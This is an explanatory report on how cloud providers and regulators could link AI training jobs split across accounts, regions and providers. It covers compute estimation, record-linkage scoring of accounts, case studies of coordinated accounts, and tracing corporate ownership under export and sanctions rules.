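# Linking AI training jobs split across accounts, regions and cloud providers

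## What a split training run is and what it means to link its parts

Linking AI training jobs means establishing that computing work in separate accounts, regions or cloud providers all goes to build one model. A developer can split the training of a large model this way, usually for ordinary business reasons and possibly to stay below a size at which a legal duty begins. Each cloud provider then holds records of only its own portion.

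A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. The computers take a batch of text, predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one), measure the error, change the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeat with the next batch. A training run is the whole computation that produces one model. A job is a piece of computing work that one account runs at one provider, a company that rents out computing capacity. ("Operator" is a broader term that also includes whoever runs the data center.) A run may take many jobs even when nobody intends to divide it, because hardware fails and engineers stop and restart the work. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which training can continue on the same machines or elsewhere.

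### Counting the computation

The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. FLOP is a total, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, presents two ways to estimate the total.

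The parameter-based method starts from the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, a rule of thumb that Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, also use. Hence:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A provider can seldom apply this formula, because it does not know the inputs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, note that providers typically cannot inspect a customer's code, data or training settings. The hardware-based method needs none of these:

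total FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × useful FLOP per second per chip

Billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. The speed the chips achieved is harder to know because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Nvidia lists the H100 chip's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second in the number format common in training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model at 430 trillion per chip on 8,192 H100s and 380 trillion on 16,384. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports 558 trillion. Within that range of speeds, an estimate based only on chips and hours can be nearly 50% too high or about a third too low, even when the customer has nothing to hide.

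Heim and colleagues call the hardware product a customer's "compute budget". It is an upper limit on the compute used for training, because some of the chips may have been idle and others may have done unrelated work.

### Accounts, billing entities, regions and resellers

A customer uses an account to rent machines and storage and to decide who may use them. Companies commonly hold many accounts, for instance one per team, product or subsidiary. The billing entity is the person or firm that receives the invoice, and one invoice can cover many accounts. A region is a group of a provider's data centers in one area. The customer chooses a region when it rents machines, and a single account can rent in several regions.

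A reseller buys capacity from a cloud provider and sells it on, so the provider invoices the reseller and may have little record of the firm that uses the chips. Providers can reduce such gaps with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which they establish who a customer is and who owns it. Heim and colleagues still list robustly linking cloud accounts to particular people and entities among the work that remains.

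### Dividing a run in sequence or in parallel

In a sequential split, jobs run one after another. The first job trains the model part of the way and saves a checkpoint, and the next job loads that checkpoint and continues training, perhaps in another account or at another provider. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward way to split a run because it changes only the logistics and leaves the technical work almost the same.

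In a parallel split, jobs run at the same time on copies of one model. Each copy trains on different data, and at intervals the copies exchange their updates to stay alike, which is called synchronization. In conventional training, this happens after every batch and requires very fast connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes one of the newer methods that need much less bandwidth between distant data centers. A developer can also combine the two arrangements by running several jobs in parallel for some weeks and then moving to other machines.

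The two kinds of split leave different traces. A sequential split needs one large transfer at each handover, while a parallel split needs traffic between the sites for as long as the jobs run together.

### Why developers spread the work

Recent engineering papers most often give electricity as the reason for splitting a training run. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, estimate that the largest runs draw well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and few places can add that much load quickly. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building but used more than 100,000 across several for Llama 4, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that limits on power and the grid now push the company towards separate regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*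 describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, spread over new data centers beside 23 existing gas plants and joined by 4,800 km of optical fiber, and judges it technically feasible.

A developer may also move a run between sites to use cheap or clean power. *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows* (2026) trained a 561-million-parameter model on three small clusters, using past grid data to simulate periods of surplus renewable power. The model was tiny by commercial standards, but a provider that sees jobs start and stop at odd hours in different regions could simply be seeing a schedule that follows cheap or clean power.

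Scarcity is another reason to split a training run. A customer that wants 20,000 chips may find 8,000 free in one region and the rest elsewhere. Public researchers have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training one model of 0.6 billion parameters across the supercomputers LUMI, Frontier and Snellius, because a single allocation from such a facility is too small for training a language model. These machines have different operators and share neither a file system nor a network, so an innocent split run can look just like a suspicious one. *ScaleAcross* (2026), a study of network design, also cites resilience, fuller use of existing hardware, and rules that keep data inside a country as reasons to split training.

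Price and contracts also matter, because providers charge different rates and a developer may have committed to spend money with more than one of them. Heim and colleagues mention, for example, that Anthropic has partnerships with both Amazon and Google, though these partnerships alone don't show where any particular model was trained.

Google's Gemini 2.5 is a well-documented case of a large model trained across data centers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's own report, describes a parallel, synchronized computation over several groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in multiple data centers. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but the software continued with fewer chips while the failed portion recovered, and the chips spent 93.4% of the total time computing. One program coordinated all the chips. Google owned the chips and the model, so nobody had to infer from outside that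 the parts belonged together.

A developer may also split a run to stay under a regulatory threshold. Some rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute, such as the 10^26 FLOP in California's SB 53 and the 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act cited in the forum post *estimating llm training flops on the nvidia jetson orin nano*. Compute structuring means splitting or altering computing work to avoid a rule that depends on the work's size or type. The term comes from finance, where people break a large payment into small ones so that the bank does not report it. Kryś and colleagues think that recent training methods make parallel structuring much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it. The layout of the jobs does not reveal the motive, because a developer short of electricity could divide a run in the same way as one avoiding a report.

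### An illustration in four shares

As an illustration, suppose a developer trains a model of 400 billion parameters with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. One hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so the chips must perform about 1.16 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is within the range Meta reported for Llama 3, the run needs about 29,000 chips. The parameter-based formula gives 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so the model trains on about 42 trillion tokens.

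Now divide the run into four equal shares of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. What each account has to rent depends on the kind of split:

| Arrangement | Chips per job | Length of each job | Time until the model is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | about 29,000 | 100 days | 100 days |
| Four jobs in parallel | about 7,200 | 100 days | 100 days |
| Four jobs in sequence, large clusters | about 29,000 | 25 days | 100 days |
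| Four jobs in sequence, small clusters | about 7,200 | 100 days | 400 days |

A developer who splits a run sequentially therefore needs just as large a cluster, unless they accept a much longer wait. Each share is below 10^26 FLOP but above 10^25, so whether the split brings the work under a threshold depends on the rule.

The chip counts are rough. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, with the chips at 34% of their peak speed. With the peak speed given above, the same inputs give about 38,000, so their estimate is best treated as an order of magnitude. A run on newer, faster chips would need fewer.

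### Common control and common run

Two accounts are under common control when the same person or corporate group controls both. Two jobs belong to a common run when they train the same model. Evidence of common control does not prove a common run, or vice versa.

Suppose payment records link all four accounts, each with its share of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, to one company. That company may have trained a single model with 10^26 FLOP, four models with 2.5 × 10^25 each, or one model in the first account while using the other three to answer questions from the public. Heim and colleagues make the same point about a single set of rented chips, which can serve one large training run, several small ones, or the operation of a finished model. Adding up all the compute under common control is still useful, because if the total is below a threshold, no run confined to those accounts can have crossed it.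 A total above the threshold doesn't show what the jobs were doing.

In the opposite case, the parts of one training run belong to different owners. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates many sites, from decentralised training, in which many parties contribute computing power and no central body directs the work. Their example of many contributors is INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet. Anyone searching for a shared owner behind the contributors' machines would find none, although all the contributors worked on the same model. The same could be true of a model trained by a consortium of universities.

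Both levels can produce false links, which join unrelated accounts or jobs, and missed links, which leave related ones separate. An operator that treated common control as proof of a common run would make false links every time a large company ran two projects at once. An operator that looked for a common run only among accounts with the same owner would miss every run split between different owners.

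The boundary of a common run is also sometimes unclear. Anyone can download a published model and train it further, which is technically a continuation from someone else's checkpoint, just as in a sequential split. Whether the original and later training count as one run depends on which rule is being applied and can't be determined from logs alone.

### Three settings

How much an operator has to prove depends on where the parts are. If they all run under one account in several regions, it is clear that one customer controls them, and the operator only has to show that they belong to the same training run. Providers sell this arrangement. The web page *multicluster training* quotes Scott Guthrie, who leads Microsoft's cloud business, describing a network that joins multiple Azure regions into "one giant AI supercomputer". Heim and colleagues consider detection across one provider's data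 centers relatively straightforward, since the provider holds the records for all of them.

When a run is split across several accounts at one provider, it is also unclear whether the same party controls them. The provider still has the customer details and usage records for every account, and it can compare them without permission from anyone outside the company.

When a run is split across several providers, each hosts only part of it. In the illustration, four companies would each have a customer using about 7,200 chips and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and no single company's accounts would add up to 10^26 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Six such sites would be enough for the run in the illustration.

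A reseller can combine capacity from two providers into a single account for the customer by buying from both and offering it under one login. Each provider then knows only the reseller and its own half of the chips.

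## Matching accounts through identity, device and payment records

A provider that suspects that one customer controls several accounts can start with its own customer records, which show who opened each account, who pays for it and which computers people use to log in. Matching records are evidence that the same customer controls two accounts. They also narrow the search for a training run split across accounts, because the provider has far fewer jobs to compare.

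### What providers know about a customer

Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and found that they already collect names, billing addresses, card data, IP addresses, device identifiers, language settings, and the date and time of access. AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2025) lists more, including bank details, tax numbers, government-issued identity information, logs of the commands customers send, and credit histories from credit bureaus. Google Cloud's privacy notice (2023) adds job titles and the settings of the machines and storage a customer has rented. AWS also notes that a person who has used more than one email address may have more than one account. Comparing the other details can show that these accounts belong to the same person.

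Providers verify only some of this information. To open an account with AWS, a customer needs a valid payment method and a phone that can receive a code. AWS also places a temporary one-dollar charge on each new card to confirm that the card is valid and has not been reported lost or stolen. The charge does not confirm that the card belongs to the named customer. According to AWS's *Managing your payment verifications*, some banks add a stronger check and may ask for an approval in their app or a code, which they send only to the card's registered owner. Google sometimes asks paying customers for more information to verify their identity, and it may consult outside verification services.

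India has stricter rules. Since April 2022, directions from CERT-In, the country's computer emergency response team, have required cloud providers to hold validated names and contact details. AWS's *Manage accounts in India* says a business must supply a certificate of incorporation or a tax card. AWS checks that the document's number is valid and that the name on it matches the customer's. The Indian provider E2E Networks, according to its *Customer validation*, checks the identity of the person who signed up before the account can create anything. That person may be an employee, so even this check can leave the owner of the business unknown.

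| Item | How the provider gets it | What the usual check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Email address, phone number | The customer enters it | Someone can receive messages there |
| Payment card | The customer enters it | The card works; with some banks, the cardholder approved its use |
| Bank account | The customer enters it | Once a payment arrives, that the account exists |
| Name and postal address | The customer enters them | Often nothing; in India, that the name matches an official document |
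| IP address, device identifier, access times | The provider's systems record them | Which connection and device someone used, and when, but not who it was |

Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this information but can hardly alter the billing records showing which hardware they rented and for how long. Record matching is therefore most reliable for customers who aren't trying to hide, such as a company whose teams opened accounts separately.

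How long a provider keeps each kind of record also matters. According to the August 2023 notice, Google Cloud keeps most kinds of customer data for up to 180 days but payment records typically for at least five years, and it keeps login data longer when it suspects fraud. In the slowest arrangement from the earlier illustration, four 100-day jobs run one after another. When the fourth job starts, the newest login records from the first are 200 days old, so the provider may have deleted them, but it would still have the payment records.

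### From records to scored pairs

Statisticians call it record linkage when they decide whether two records that share no reliable identifier refer to the same person or firm. Software first cleans the records. It puts names and addresses into one format, so that "Example Ltd." and "EXAMPLE LIMITED" match, and writes phone numbers in international form. It replaces each card number with the same code wherever the card appears, so that analysts can compare cards without seeing the numbers. It also groups neighboring IP addresses into network ranges, because an office's address may change from day to day within one range.

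Next, the software compares accounts in pairs. For each item, the two accounts can agree, disagree or lack data on one side. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts, so 100,000 accounts make about 5 billion pairs. Most pairs have nothing in common, so the software can save time by comparing only those that share at least one fairly distinctive item, such as a card, a phone number or a network range.

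The comparison then needs a score, since a shared card means much more than a shared city. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians in Canada, published the standard method in 1969. It uses two probabilities for each item:

- m is the chance that the item agrees for two accounts under common control.
- u is the chance that it agrees for two unrelated accounts.

The score starts from the prior odds, which are the odds that a randomly picked pair of accounts belongs together, before anyone looks at its records. An item that agrees adds log2(m/u) to the score, and one that disagrees adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Missing data add nothing. The score is measured in bits, and each added bit doubles the odds that the accounts belong together.

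A provider can estimate u by drawing random pairs of accounts from its own database, because almost all of them are unrelated. Estimating m is harder because it requires pairs already known to be under common control. The provider could use accounts that share an invoice, but their owners made no effort to keep them separate and probably reuse cards and addresses more than other customers do. An m estimated from these pairs may be too high for accounts that are deliberately kept separate, which are the ones the provider most needs to find.

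### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 of the 5 billion pairs are under common control. The prior odds are then one to a million, or −19.9 bits. Suppose also that two accounts share a payment card and a network range but have different customer names.

| Evidence | m | u | Bits | Odds of common control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any comparison | | | −19.9 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
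| Same card | 0.6 | 0.00001 | +15.9 | 1 to 17 |
| Same network range | 0.5 | 0.001 | +9.0 | 30 to 1 |
| Different names | 0.4 | 0.0001 | −0.7 | 18 to 1 |

Odds of 18 to 1 are a probability of about 95%. The different names barely matter, because in this example 60% of the pairs under common control have different names.

A matching card is weak evidence on its own. With a 0.00001 chance that two unrelated accounts share a card, 5 billion pairs would include about 50,000 unrelated pairs with the same card, against 3,000 related ones. If the provider has no card on file for one of the accounts, matches on network range and names give a probability of only about 1 in 3,300 that the accounts are related. If it has both cards and they differ, the probability falls to about 1 in 8,300.

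With the same numbers, a strict rule that links only pairs sharing both a card and a network range misses 3,500 of the 5,000 true pairs and makes about 50 false links. A looser rule would find more true pairs but make many more false links.

### Why the bits do not always add up

Adding the bits is correct only if the items are independent, both among related pairs and among unrelated pairs. Unrelated accounts that share a card must therefore be no more likely than other unrelated accounts to share a network range. In practice they often are more likely to. For example, an agency that pays for several clients' accounts with one card probably also logs in to all of them from its own office.

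Suppose that one in five of the unrelated pairs with the same card also share a network range. For these pairs, u is 0.2 instead of 0.001, so the shared network range adds only 1.3 bits instead of the 9.0 in the table. The probability drops from about 95% to about 8%. About 10,000 unrelated pairs now share both the card and the network range, compared with the 50 we would expect if the two were independent.

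An account's IP address, time zone, language and device identifier may all come from one laptop, so an analyst who scores them separately counts that laptop four times. The analyst can instead treat these fields as a single item, or can estimate u (the probability that unrelated accounts match) for the network range using only unrelated pairs that already share a card. Either way, the provider needs enough examples of unrelated accounts that look alike, and a small provider may not have them.

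Using a single u for each item is also crude, and it is better to calculate u for each value from how often that value occurs. A shared network range is good evidence if it belongs to one small office, but nearly worthless if a mobile carrier assigns it to thousands of subscribers. Similarly, a card that appears on two accounts is much stronger evidence than one that appears on 500.

### Grouping pairs into clusters

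After scoring, the provider sets a threshold and treats every pair above it as a link. Accounts connected by a chain of links form a cluster. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a phone number with C, all three go into one cluster even though A and C have nothing in common. This helps the provider group the accounts of a company whose teams each registered in their own way.

A single false link can create many false matches. If it joins a cluster of 40 accounts to an unrelated cluster of 60, it puts 2,400 unrelated pairs of accounts under one supposed owner. If the provider then adds up the compute in the merged cluster, the total may pass a threshold that neither customer came near. A person should therefore review any link that is the only connection between two large clusters.

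The number of pairs is also a poor guide to the number of customers. One customer with 100 accounts produces 4,950 pairs, nearly all of the 5,000 in the example.

### Coordinated accounts at Facebook

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a very large-scale test of account clustering. The system, SynchroTrap, looked for groups of Facebook and Instagram accounts that repeatedly did the same thing at about the same time. It used behavior and network addresses, not names or payment details.

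The system counted two actions as a match if they involved the same object, such as an IP address or a Facebook page, and happened within a set period of each other, for instance one hour. The similarity of two accounts was the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions across both accounts. If each account acted ten times and eight actions matched, the similarity would be 8/(10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. The system then linked pairs whose similarity was above a threshold and grouped the connected accounts into clusters.

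Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, which makes about 1.8 × 10^17 possible pairs, so the researchers compared only accounts that had acted on the same object. Even this was slow for the most popular objects. Most IP addresses served fewer than 100 users a day, but a few served more than 100,000, and sharing one of those few was very little evidence that two accounts were linked.

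In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples of the accounts and confirmed that 99.0% to 100% of those sampled were malicious, depending on the activity. Facebook's existing detection methods for page likes, Instagram follows and logins had missed 76% to 98% of the accounts that SynchroTrap found in those activities.

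The precision was high partly because Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, having found that almost all accounts in larger clusters were malicious. The percentages also don't measure whether accounts were grouped correctly, which is what matters for split training runs. Staff judged only whether each account was malicious, so a cluster that wrongly joined two separate campaigns would still have scored 100%. The 
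percentages also exclude coordinated accounts that the system missed.

Cao and colleagues also reported that only 28.6% of the accounts used to promote rogue apps were fake. Attackers had taken over 42.9% with malware and another 21.4% by tricking the owners. An investigator who relied on identity records would have been led to the owners of the stolen accounts, who had nothing to do with the campaign. A cloud provider could be misled in the same way if someone hijacks a customer's account.

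### Linked accounts at Anthropic

A more recent case involves accounts that paid for access to a language model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used services that resell access.

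To link the accounts and attribute them, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany each request) and signs of common infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The evidence differed from one company to another:

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing; metadata that led to individual researchers |
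| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types and several access routes, which according to Anthropic made it harder to recognize them as one operation. Anthropic mentions shared payment methods only for DeepSeek, by far the smallest of the three campaigns. It attributed the two larger campaigns using other evidence, so a provider may have to link accounts without a shared payment method, the evidence that contributed most in the worked example.

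One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Matching the accounts' records could show that they had a common operator, but Anthropic needed the requests themselves to tell which ones came from an AI company.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, but it gives no error rates and does not describe how an outsider could check the attributions. The company also has an interest in the findings, since it supports export controls and argues in the same post that these campaigns strengthen the case for them. Its account is good evidence that a provider can connect thousands of accounts through technical records, but much weaker evidence of how often such connections are wrong.

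### Large corporate buyers

A customer splitting a training run would look quite different. In the earlier illustration, each account rents about 7,200 chips, which only a well-funded organization can afford. Such a customer normally negotiates a contract and pays by invoice and bank transfer, so there may be no card to match. It also has only four accounts, and SynchroTrap filtered out clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. A 100-day training job produces far fewer account actions to compare than a spam campaign does.

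Anthropic could also examine what its customers asked the model to do. A company that rents out chips usually can't, so it has less other evidence to use when the account records are inconclusive. Signs of fraud are also an unreliable way to link accounts, because the accounts may belong to registered companies with genuine documents.

A smaller population does help in one respect, by raising the prior odds. Suppose a provider has 300 accounts large enough to matter, and 10 pairs among them are under common control. These accounts make only 44,850 pairs, so the prior odds are about 1 to 4,500 instead of 1 to a million. If two accounts share a network range but have different names, the probability of common control is now about 1 in 16, compared with 1 in 3,300 in the larger population. That is still far from proof, but it justifies a closer look, and 300 accounts are few enough for people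 to review. However, ten known pairs are too few to estimate m with any confidence.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argue that providers should be responsible for noticing when a single entity acts as several customers. They think existing fraud checks probably do this already, but they provide no measurements. The identity checks they propose would give providers better information for matching large companies, including proof of incorporation, the registered office, a tax number and the names of directors. The tax number is especially useful because two unrelated companies should never have the same one.

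### Common causes of false links

Agencies and consultants probably cause many of the false links among business accounts. A firm that sets up cloud services for 50 clients may leave its own phone number, address and card on all 50 accounts. Resellers have the same effect. Google Cloud allows an authorized reseller to view a customer's billing details and change the account's password, so the reseller's staff will log in to many customers' accounts. Those accounts then share the reseller's card, device and network, even though the customers are unrelated.

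Shared offices and universities put unrelated groups on one network. Some of the addresses that Cao and colleagues traced belonged to public internet access points, and others to hosting companies and cloud services, including Amazon's. An engineer who moves from one startup to another may keep the same phone number or laptop, which will make the two companies seem connected for a while.

A provider can reduce these errors by keeping a list of known agencies, resellers and shared networks and giving little weight to matches on their details. It shouldn't ignore these matches, because two accounts that use the same agency may still have the same owner.

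### Common causes of missed links

Missed links often arise because one company appears under several names. If a customer gives a contact and billing address in India, AWS contracts through a separate local company, Amazon Web Services India Private Limited, which invoices in rupees. The Indian identity check requires the customer's name to match its Indian document exactly. A US developer with an Indian subsidiary will therefore have two legal names at AWS, two kinds of registration number and probably two bank accounts. Even when the check works as intended, it confirms a name that differs from the parent's.

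Google Cloud also makes some contracts through different affiliates, and the affiliate that signs the contract is responsible for the personal data it uses for billing. Getting access to the records may be a smaller problem than matching them. AWS's notice, for instance, allows the company to share customer information with Amazon's other affiliates under certain conditions. But even if one analyst can see both accounts, the names, banks and tax numbers still differ, so the match score stays low. The accounts are connected because one company owns the other, and the customer records may not include that fact.

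## Tracing subsidiaries, shell companies and resellers to one owner

Companies in the same group, such as a US developer and its Indian subsidiary, may have no customer details in common. An investigator then has to find out who owns each one, mainly from company registries and annual accounts.

### From the customer to the ultimate parent

The investigator starts with the exact legal name and registration number of the company that signed the contract. In many countries, the registry lists that company's directors, address and shareholders. If a shareholder is another company, the investigator looks it up in its own country's registry, and repeats this until they reach the ultimate parent, which has no company above it. The parent's accounts often list its subsidiaries, which the investigator can then check, since some of them may rent chips too.

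Sometimes a company registry lists a subsidiary's ultimate owner directly. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) examines Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that describes its business as "providing procurement activities". Singapore's registry lists its immediate parent as Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding and its ultimate parent as Alibaba Group Holding. Apex's name doesn't suggest a link to Alibaba, but its registered address is in a building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease.

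Company registries do not always show who ultimately owns a company. Some do not publish shareholders, and sometimes the registered shareholder holds the shares for someone else. A shell company, which has little or no staff or business of its own, leaves few other records to check. Many shell companies are lawful and exist only to hold shares, so finding one is a reason to keep looking but is weak evidence of concealment.

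### Four tests of ownership

Which companies count as one group depends on the test used. Under a majority-ownership test, a company belongs to whoever owns at least half of it. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses this kind of test for sanctions. According to The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), OFAC treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly.

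A control test is based on who can make the company's decisions, whether through votes, board seats, management rights or contracts. Counting shares can miss such arrangements. For instance, Alibaba Group Holding has contractual rights to the profits of Alibaba's business in China.

A headquarters test is based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its head office. US export rules already used this test for certain advanced chips, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, and a November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also uses it. The place of registration can be misleading. For example, Alibaba's top company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but the group runs its business from China. The test also sorts companies by country, so two companies that both meet it may have different owners.

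The search for a company's beneficial owner continues until it reaches an individual. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it.

### An ownership chain on which the tests disagree

Suppose Alder, an invented company headquartered in country X, owns 60% of Birch, which owns 60% of Cedar. Alder also owns 40% of Dogwood and has the right to appoint most of its directors. Alder's founder holds 30% of its shares but a majority of the votes. Small investors hold the remaining shares in the four companies. Cedar and Dogwood rent chips from different providers.

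| Test | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership, checked link by link | Belongs to Alder (60%, then 60%) | Does not belong to Alder (40%) |
| Majority ownership, with the stakes multiplied | Does not belong to Alder (36%) | Does not belong to Alder (40%) |
| Control | Belongs to Alder | Belongs to Alder |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Country X | Country X if board control makes Alder the parent; otherwise Dogwood's own country |
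| Beneficial owner by a 25% share | Nobody (the founder has 10.8%) | Nobody (the founder has 12%) |
| Beneficial owner by control | The founder | The founder |

The two ways of calculating majority ownership give different answers for Cedar. Multiplying 60% by 60% gives Alder 36% of Cedar's value, which is less than a majority. If each link is checked separately, Alder counts as Cedar's majority owner, because it has a majority of Birch and can direct how Birch votes its own majority in Cedar. Checking each link is better for finding common control, because an owner with a 36% share of the profits can still have complete power over decisions.

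If Cedar and Dogwood each carried out one of the four shares in the earlier illustration, a provider or regulator would attribute 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to Alder under the link-by-link test and 5 × 10^25 FLOP under the control test. The control test is closest to what an investigator wants to know, but it is the hardest to apply from outside because Alder's power over Dogwood's board may appear only in a private shareholder agreement. The investigator can use shareholdings to find the clear cases, then ask the customer for documents about large minority stakes.

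### US records of beneficial owners

The Corporate Transparency Act originally required most small US companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they did not have to name owners who are US persons. FinCEN may have changed the rule's scope since.

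Even the original system would have been of limited use to a cloud provider, because it exempted many large companies and Congress never opened the database to the public. A provider that wants to know who owns a customer formed in Delaware therefore has to ask the customer or buy the information from a commercial data company.

### The suspended affiliates rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of companies to which exporters may send certain goods only with a license. Historically, a listing did not cover legally separate subsidiaries that BIS had not named. In September 2025, BIS issued *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (the Affiliates Rule), which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies. The data company Kharon expected the rule to reach thousands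 of subsidiaries, according to *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*, a Reuters report in The Sun.

The rule is not in force as of December 2026. Following a trade agreement with China, BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025, through November 9, 2026, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). On the last day of that period, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, without changing the rule. The rule will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts again. OFAC's separate 50% rule continues to apply.

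Like OFAC's test, the Affiliates Rule adds stakes together. The National Law Review gives the example of two listed companies that own 30% and 20% of a third, which together reach the threshold. If the two owners are unrelated and neither controls the company, an investigator who used the rule to test for common control would make a false link. The rule would also miss Dogwood, because it covers ownership but not control through board seats.

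Providers could copy the rule's procedure for incomplete information. An exporter that knows a listed company has a stake in a foreign customer, but cannot establish whether the stake reaches 50%, must resolve the question, obtain a license or confirm that an exception applies before going ahead. A provider adding up compute could likewise record an uncertain link as unresolved and ask for more documents. A simple yes-or-no system would have to treat the companies as separate.

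### Resellers

When the provider's customer is a reseller, tracing its ownership identifies the reseller's owners, who may have nothing to do with the model being trained.

In *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly and Saade (2025) examine how to stop hackers from renting US servers for attacks. They observe that layers of resellers make it even harder to hold attackers accountable. They also note that a reseller typically has its customers' registration details but cannot see what those customers do on the machines, while the provider has records of the activity but may not know the user's name. Connecting a user to a computing job therefore requires both sets of records, and each additional reseller in the chain is another company that must cooperate with the investigator.

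A reseller that rents 21,600 chips from one provider may be supplying a single developer, three developers with 7,200 chips each, or hundreds of small firms, and the provider's invoice would be the same in each case. If the provider counts the account as one customer, it may group many unrelated users together. If one developer instead rents through three resellers, the provider sees three companies with different owners, even if all the chips are in its own buildings.

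A provider can reduce the problem by contractually requiring resellers to identify large users and their ultimate parent companies. Kelly and Saade suggest that providers could also carry out customer checks on their resellers' behalf. However, they doubt that checking identity at sign-up reduces abuse enough to justify the cost, and they would prefer that providers manage risk throughout the life of an account. Microsoft partly funded their work, and their working group consisted mainly of cloud companies, which would have to pay for the checks. Their conclusion also concerns small servers that attackers rent and abandon quickly. For a customer that wants thousands of chips for months, an ownership check costs very little compared with the contract.

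### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of helping Chinese companies gain access to the Nvidia chips it bought. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) cites filings showing that the company began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*.

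The newspaper traced Megaspeed's owners through Singapore's registry. Ownership passed to Huang Le Limited in March 2023 and to the newly formed Swiftdata that November. Swiftdata holds all 10 million Megaspeed shares, and the two companies have the same sole director and the same company secretary. These records show that the two are under common control, but not who is ultimately in charge. The newspaper names no owner above Swiftdata.

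When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address, they found an interior design firm that said it had occupied the unit for more than four years. The firm's co-founder said he did not know Swiftdata or Megaspeed. Swiftdata's company secretary also served the design firm, so a program that matched addresses and officers would have linked the two businesses, probably wrongly.

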